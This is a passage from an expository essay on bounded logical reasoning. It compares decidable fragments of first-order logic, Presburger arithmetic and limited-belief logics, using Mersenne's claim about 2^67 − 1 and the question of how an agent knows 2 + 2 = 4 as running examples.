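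The growing list of theorems can describe Mersenne's knowledge fairly well if a suitable process supplies them. If theorems arrive in order of proof length, 2 + 2 = 4 comes long before the factorization of 2^67 − 1. The proofs can use lemmas, such as the rules of long multiplication, so the order doesn't depend on counting instances of the axioms. Tautological consequence is still transitive, so Gaifman's objection to limits on proof length doesn't apply.

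But this description depends entirely on the order of the list. Another process could supply x + 0 = x on day 1 and 0 + 0 = 0 a million days later, and the theorems about logical inductors would still hold. Those theorems therefore don't explain why the step from the axiom to 0 + 0 = 0 is easy. A person asked for 4,817 + 0 substitutes 4,817 for x in the axiom, whereas the deductive process issues its theorems in a fixed order regardless of the question. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't choose what to think about.

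## Decidable reasoning with quantifiers

Someone who infers 4,817 + 0 = 4,817 from "for every x, x + 0 = x" is reasoning with a quantifier. Propositional closure leaves out all such reasoning because no algorithm decides first-order validity. That result applies to first-order logic as a whole, but many weaker systems allow some reasoning with quantifiers and are still decidable. Schwering and Lakemeyer's *Decidable Reasoning in a First-Order Logic of Limited Conditional Belief* describes two main ways to build such a system, which are to restrict the language or to keep the whole language and restrict the inferences.

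### Smaller languages

The oldest restriction allows only one-place predicates, such as "x is a man", and no relations. Leopold Löwenheim showed in 1915 that validity is then decidable. Suppose all men are mortal and Socrates is a man. The two predicates sort objects into four kinds: mortal men, immortal men, other mortals and everything else. The truth of a general sentence depends only on which kinds have members, so there are 15 cases to check. "All men are mortal" rules out the eight cases with immortal men. In the other seven, every man is mortal, so Socrates is too. With ten predicates there are 1,024 kinds and about 10^308 cases, although better methods don't check them all.

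This language is too weak to express an argument usually credited to Augustus De Morgan: all horses are animals, so every horse's head is an animal's head. The conclusion needs the relation "x is the head of y". A second restriction allows relations but only two variables, which a sentence can reuse, and this is enough to express De Morgan's argument. Dana Scott proved this language decidable in 1962, and Michael Mortimer extended the result to include identity in 1975.

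A third restriction, from 1998, allows any number of variables but requires each quantifier to have a guard, an atomic condition that mentions every free variable in the statement it guards. For example, "x is near y" is the guard in "for every x and every y, if x is near y, then if y is a grizzly cub, x is in danger". An agent with this language can work out that Kelly is in danger.

| Language | It can express | It can't express | Can a given sentence be true? |
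|---|---|---|---|
| One-place predicates | All men are mortal | Everyone knows someone | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Two variables | Everyone knows everyone | If x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Guarded quantifiers | If x gives y to z, then z owns y | Everyone knows everyone | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The last column gives the difficulty of deciding whether a sentence can be true. An algorithm that decides this can also test validity, since a sentence is valid when its negation can't be true. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose "yes" answers all have examples that an algorithm can check in exponential time. 2EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in doubly exponential time, like 2^(2^n). If P = NP, there is a polynomial-time method for recognizing tautologies, but there is provably no such method for any of these three languages.

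None of these languages can express arithmetic. In each language, any sentence that can be true is true in some world with finitely many objects. The Peano axioms require every number to have a successor, different numbers to have different successors, and 0 to be the successor of no number. Only an infinite world can satisfy all three requirements.

### Addition without multiplication

Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929 that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is decidable. His method removes quantifiers one at a time. For example, "for some y, x = y + y" means that x is even, so "2 divides x" can replace it. The claim that every number is even or odd then becomes "for every x, 2 divides x or x + 1", which can be checked by trying the two possible remainders. Once all the quantifiers are gone, a calculation determines whether the original statement is true.

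An agent that knows all the consequences of Presburger's axioms knows that 2 + 2 = 4 and that x + y = y + x for all numbers. But it can't define "x is prime", so it can't consider Goldbach's conjecture. Any property of single numbers that its language can define eventually repeats at a fixed interval, as evenness does, but the primes never do.

The agent knows too much about particular numbers. For example, "193,707,721 divides 2^67 − 1" means that 193,707,721 copies of some whole number add up to 2^67 − 1. Presburger's axioms settle every sentence in the language, so the agent knows this one. It can't believe, as Mersenne did, that 2^67 − 1 is prime without contradicting itself and so believing everything.

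Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any algorithm that decides Presburger arithmetic takes at least 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentences of n symbols, where c is a positive constant and n is large enough. If c were 1/10, a sentence of 100 symbols could take 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308.

The difficulty comes from multiplication, which the language can express up to a limit. Every number below m² can be written as ab + c + d, with a, b, c and d all below m. (When m is 4, for instance, 15 = 3 × 3 + 3 + 3.) A formula for multiplying by numbers below m therefore yields one for multiplying by numbers below m². Fischer and Rabin found a way to make each new formula only slightly longer, so short sentences can describe very long computations. Starting from 2, seven squarings raise the limit to 2^128, more than enough to express Mersenne's claim.

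### Arithmetic, closure or decidability

Arithmetic becomes undecidable when multiplication is unlimited. In 1950 Raphael Robinson published a weak arithmetic that consists of the six Peano axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, and a seventh axiom that every number except 0 is the successor of some number. It has no induction, so it can't prove that 0 + x = x for every x. But it proves every correct sum and product of particular numbers, and it can derive each step of any computation. For every property of numbers that an algorithm can check, there is a formula F such that Robinson's axioms prove F(n) when n has the property and "not F(n)" when it doesn't.

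Now suppose that a body of knowledge K includes Robinson's axioms, is consistent, is closed under first-order logic, and is decidable. These four assumptions contradict each other:

1. List all the formulas with one free variable as F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on.
2. Call a number n "odd one out" if the sentence Fₙ(n) is not in K. Since K is decidable, an algorithm can check this property.
3. Some formula on the list, say F_d, therefore represents it. For every n, K contains F_d(n) if n is an odd one out, and "not F_d(n)" if it isn't.
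4. Ask whether d is an odd one out. If it is, F_d(d) is not in K by step 2, but K contains it by step 3.
5. If d is not an odd one out, then K contains both F_d(d) and "not F_d(d)", so K is inconsistent.

A consistent agent must therefore give up at least one of arithmetic, first-order closure and decidability. (An inconsistent agent can have all three, since an algorithm that always answers "yes" decides what it believes.) Presburger's agent gives up multiplication, so step 3 fails for it. An agent whose beliefs are closed only under propositional logic gives up first-order closure. Robinson's seven axioms are a finite base, so their propositional closure is decidable, but it doesn't include 0 + 0 = 0.

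The argument does not show how much closure an agent has to give up. Propositional closure rules out every use of a quantified axiom, far more than the argument requires.

### Belief by levels

Computer scientists who design programs that answer questions from a knowledge base have tried to give up less. In the 1980s, some of their logics let an agent accept "p" and "if p then q" but not "q", by allowing p to be both true and false. *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* (Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2004) instead proposed limiting how often the agent may reason by cases.

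The agent has an infinite list of names, and every object has exactly one of them. Its base consists of clauses, which join atomic sentences and negations of atomic sentences with "or". A clause can have "for every" in front, and it then stands for all its instances, which the agent explicitly believes without having to infer them.

The levels resemble D'Agostino's depths: at level 0 the agent can do little more than cross out alternatives, and at level k it can first split into cases up to k times. Here is a shortened version of an example from Liu and colleagues:

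- If x is compatible with y, then y is compatible with x.
- Everyone is compatible with Ann or with Bob.
- Bob is not compatible with Fred.
- Carol is compatible with Eve or with Fred.

At level 0 the agent can work out that Fred is compatible with Ann:

1. If Fred were compatible with Bob, Bob would be compatible with Fred. He isn't, so Fred is not compatible with Bob.
2. Fred is compatible with Ann or with Bob, so he is compatible with Ann.

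Both steps use an instance of a general sentence, and propositional closure would allow neither. But at level 0 the agent doesn't know that everyone is compatible with someone. For example, it can't name anyone who is certainly compatible with Carol. At level 1 it can consider two cases for each person, one where Ann is compatible with them and one where Bob is, and in both cases someone is. The agent needs level 2 to see that at least two people are compatible with Carol, because it has to split once between Ann and Bob and again between Eve and Fred.

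There are infinitely many names, but those that occur in neither the base nor the question are interchangeable, so the agent needs only a few of them to represent the rest. No sentence in this base has more than two variables, so two new names are enough at level 0. With the five names already in use, that makes seven, and the base becomes 58 clauses: 49 instances of the first sentence, seven of the second, and the other two sentences.

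### Two plus two at level 0

Schwering (2017), in *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief*, adds functions such as "+", so a base can include axioms for addition. Functions can't be nested in his language, so "x + S(y) = S(x + y)" has to be rewritten: if u is the successor of y, v is x + y, and w is the successor of v, then x + u = w. Suppose that the base also includes the facts that 1 is the successor of 0, 2 of 1, 3 of 2 and 4 of 3. The agent can then reason as follows:

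1. 2 + 0 = 2, which is an instance of "x + 0 = x".
2. 1 is the successor of 0, 2 + 0 = 2, and 3 is the successor of 2. So 2 + 1 = 3.
3. 2 is the successor of 1, 2 + 1 = 3, and 4 is the successor of 3. So 2 + 2 = 4.

None of this requires splitting into cases, so the agent knows that 2 + 2 = 4 at level 0. It also knows at once that 4,817 + 0 = 4,817. This answers the opacity objection much better than propositional closure can.

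The agent's grasp of numbers is still crude, because it treats a numeral as just a name. It can't tell from the digits that 4,817 comes after 4,816, so its base has to include that fact separately. Such an agent can also accept the axioms of arithmetic and still share Mersenne's mistake, because its base need not connect 193,707,721 with any other number. This differs from the ignorance of a person who knows how decimal numerals work but has never tried that divisor.

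### What the levels guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that their system is sound, meaning that whatever the agent believes at any level follows from its base, given the assumption about names. They also prove that the system is decidable at every level for bases made of general clauses. Schwering proves decidability for his version, so even an agent with Robinson's axioms in its base has a procedure that always finishes, though its beliefs are not closed under first-order consequence.

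Ideally, every consequence of the base would also appear at some level, and without quantifiers it does. Liu and colleagues could prove this only for questions in a certain form, because their agent can split only on clauses in its base. *Decidable Reasoning in a Fragment of the Epistemic Situation Calculus* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2014) lets the agent split on any atomic sentence, which makes "A or not A" a belief at level 1 and removes the restriction on questions. If n atomic sentences are involved, n splits are always enough, since they amount to filling in the truth table. For a base without quantifiers, the levels together therefore contain exactly its propositional closure.

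With quantifiers, some consequences may not be reached at any level. In Schwering's version, the agent makes all its splits before it considers the question. If the question is whether everyone is compatible with someone, each split settles the matter for only one person, and since there are infinitely many names, no level is high enough. Liu and colleagues let the agent split afresh for each person, so it has the answer at level 1. Schwering's program, Limbo, fills some of these gaps by rewriting questions before it starts.

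At a fixed level and without quantifiers, the reasoning takes only polynomial time. If the level is part of the question, it becomes harder than unlimited propositional reasoning is thought to be. In *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018) prove that this version is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any question an algorithm can settle with a polynomial amount of memory. It is harder because a limited agent must choose carefully which sentences to split on, while an unlimited agent can split on all of them. In one of their examples, two splits are enough only if the agent starts with the right sentence and uses the result to choose the next.

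Schwering tested the idea that a few splits are usually enough on two kinds of puzzle. On eight Sudokus that *The New York Times* rated hard, Limbo filled in an average of 44.2 cells at level 0, 11.2 at level 1 and 1.8 at level 2, and took about four seconds per puzzle. Sudokus from a list of extremely difficult ones sometimes needed level 5 and took about 50 minutes on average. In Minesweeper, with ten mines on an 8 × 8 grid, Limbo won 62 percent of games at level 0 and 87.3 percent at level 1, but higher levels added only half a percentage point. The level a Sudoku needs seems to match how hard people find it, which is good evidence for counting splits. However, the two games are a weak test of reasoning with quantifiers, because both have a fixed, finite number of cells and, as Schwering notes, neither needs much expressive power.

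### Arguments that need new individuals

Splitting into cases is only one source of difficulty. Jaakko Hintikka argued in the 1960s and 1970s that some arguments about relations are hard because one has to introduce individuals that the premises don't mention. To prove De Morgan's conclusion, for example, one takes an arbitrary horse's head, and then a horse that it belongs to. Kelly's argument, by contrast, requires no individuals other than Kelly and the cub.

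In *Hintikka on the informativeness of logical deduction*, D'Agostino and Larese (2023) find technical and conceptual problems in Hintikka's work and develop his idea differently. They extend the propositional logics of bounded depth, presented in *Depth-bounded Reasoning. Volume 1* (D'Agostino, Gabbay and colleagues, 2024), to sentences with quantifiers. Their system separates rules that introduce new individuals from rules that don't, and measures how many individuals one has to consider together. The result is a series of increasingly strong logics, all decidable according to *Towards Depth-Bounded Natural Deduction for Classical First-order Logic*, by D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil. In *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic* (2025), the same three authors outline a meaning for the quantifiers in terms of the information an agent has, along with matching rules of proof.

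This measures something that the number of splits does not, and it gives a reason to treat Kelly's inference as easier than De Morgan's. It is less helpful with Mersenne's claim, since Cole's refutation needs only two new individuals, the factors.

### Comparing the agents

The choice between arithmetic, closure and decidability applies to all the models so far:

| Model | Accepts axioms for addition and multiplication | First-order closure | Decidable |
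|---|---|---|---|
| First-order closure of Robinson's axioms | yes | yes | no |
| One-place, two-variable or guarded language | no | yes | yes |
| Presburger arithmetic | no | yes | yes |
| Propositional closure of Robinson's axioms | yes | no | yes |
| Limited belief at a fixed level | yes | no | yes |
| Gaifman's finite set of sentences | yes | no | yes |
| Logical inductor | yes | in the limit | each day's prices, but not their limits |

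Propositional closure and limited belief have the same entries, but only the agent with limited belief can use its axioms. However, limited belief isn't transitive. Liu and colleagues show that an agent can believe "p" and "if p then q" at level 1 without believing q at level 1, because it may need one split for each premise. In general the levels add up, as depths do in D'Agostino's logics, so Gaifman's objection to short proofs applies here too. A related problem is that at level 0 the agent can believe "p, and either q or r" without believing "either p and q, or p and r". So it isn't clear how to give such an agent ordinary degrees of belief, which are needed to describe Mersenne's overconfidence.

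The restricted languages don't have this problem because their agents have full first-order closure for the sentences they can express. These agents are certain of every valid sentence in their language, however long its proof, and have no opinion about sentences outside it.

Propositional closure can be extended by letting an agent reason fully with guarded sentences and treat every other quantified sentence as an opaque unit. This reasoning is decidable because each opaque sentence acts like another atomic sentence. It is also transitive, so ordinary probabilities still work. The agent can tell that Socrates is mortal and that Kelly is in danger. It can also infer 0 + 0 = 0 if its language expresses addition as a relation among three numbers, because a sentence with one variable can always use "x = x" as its guard. But the axiom that took the agent from 2 + 0 to 2 + 1 stays opaque, because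 it has five variables when written with relations and none of its atomic conditions mentions them all. The agent therefore still doesn't know that 2 + 2 = 4. Even this improved reasoning takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.
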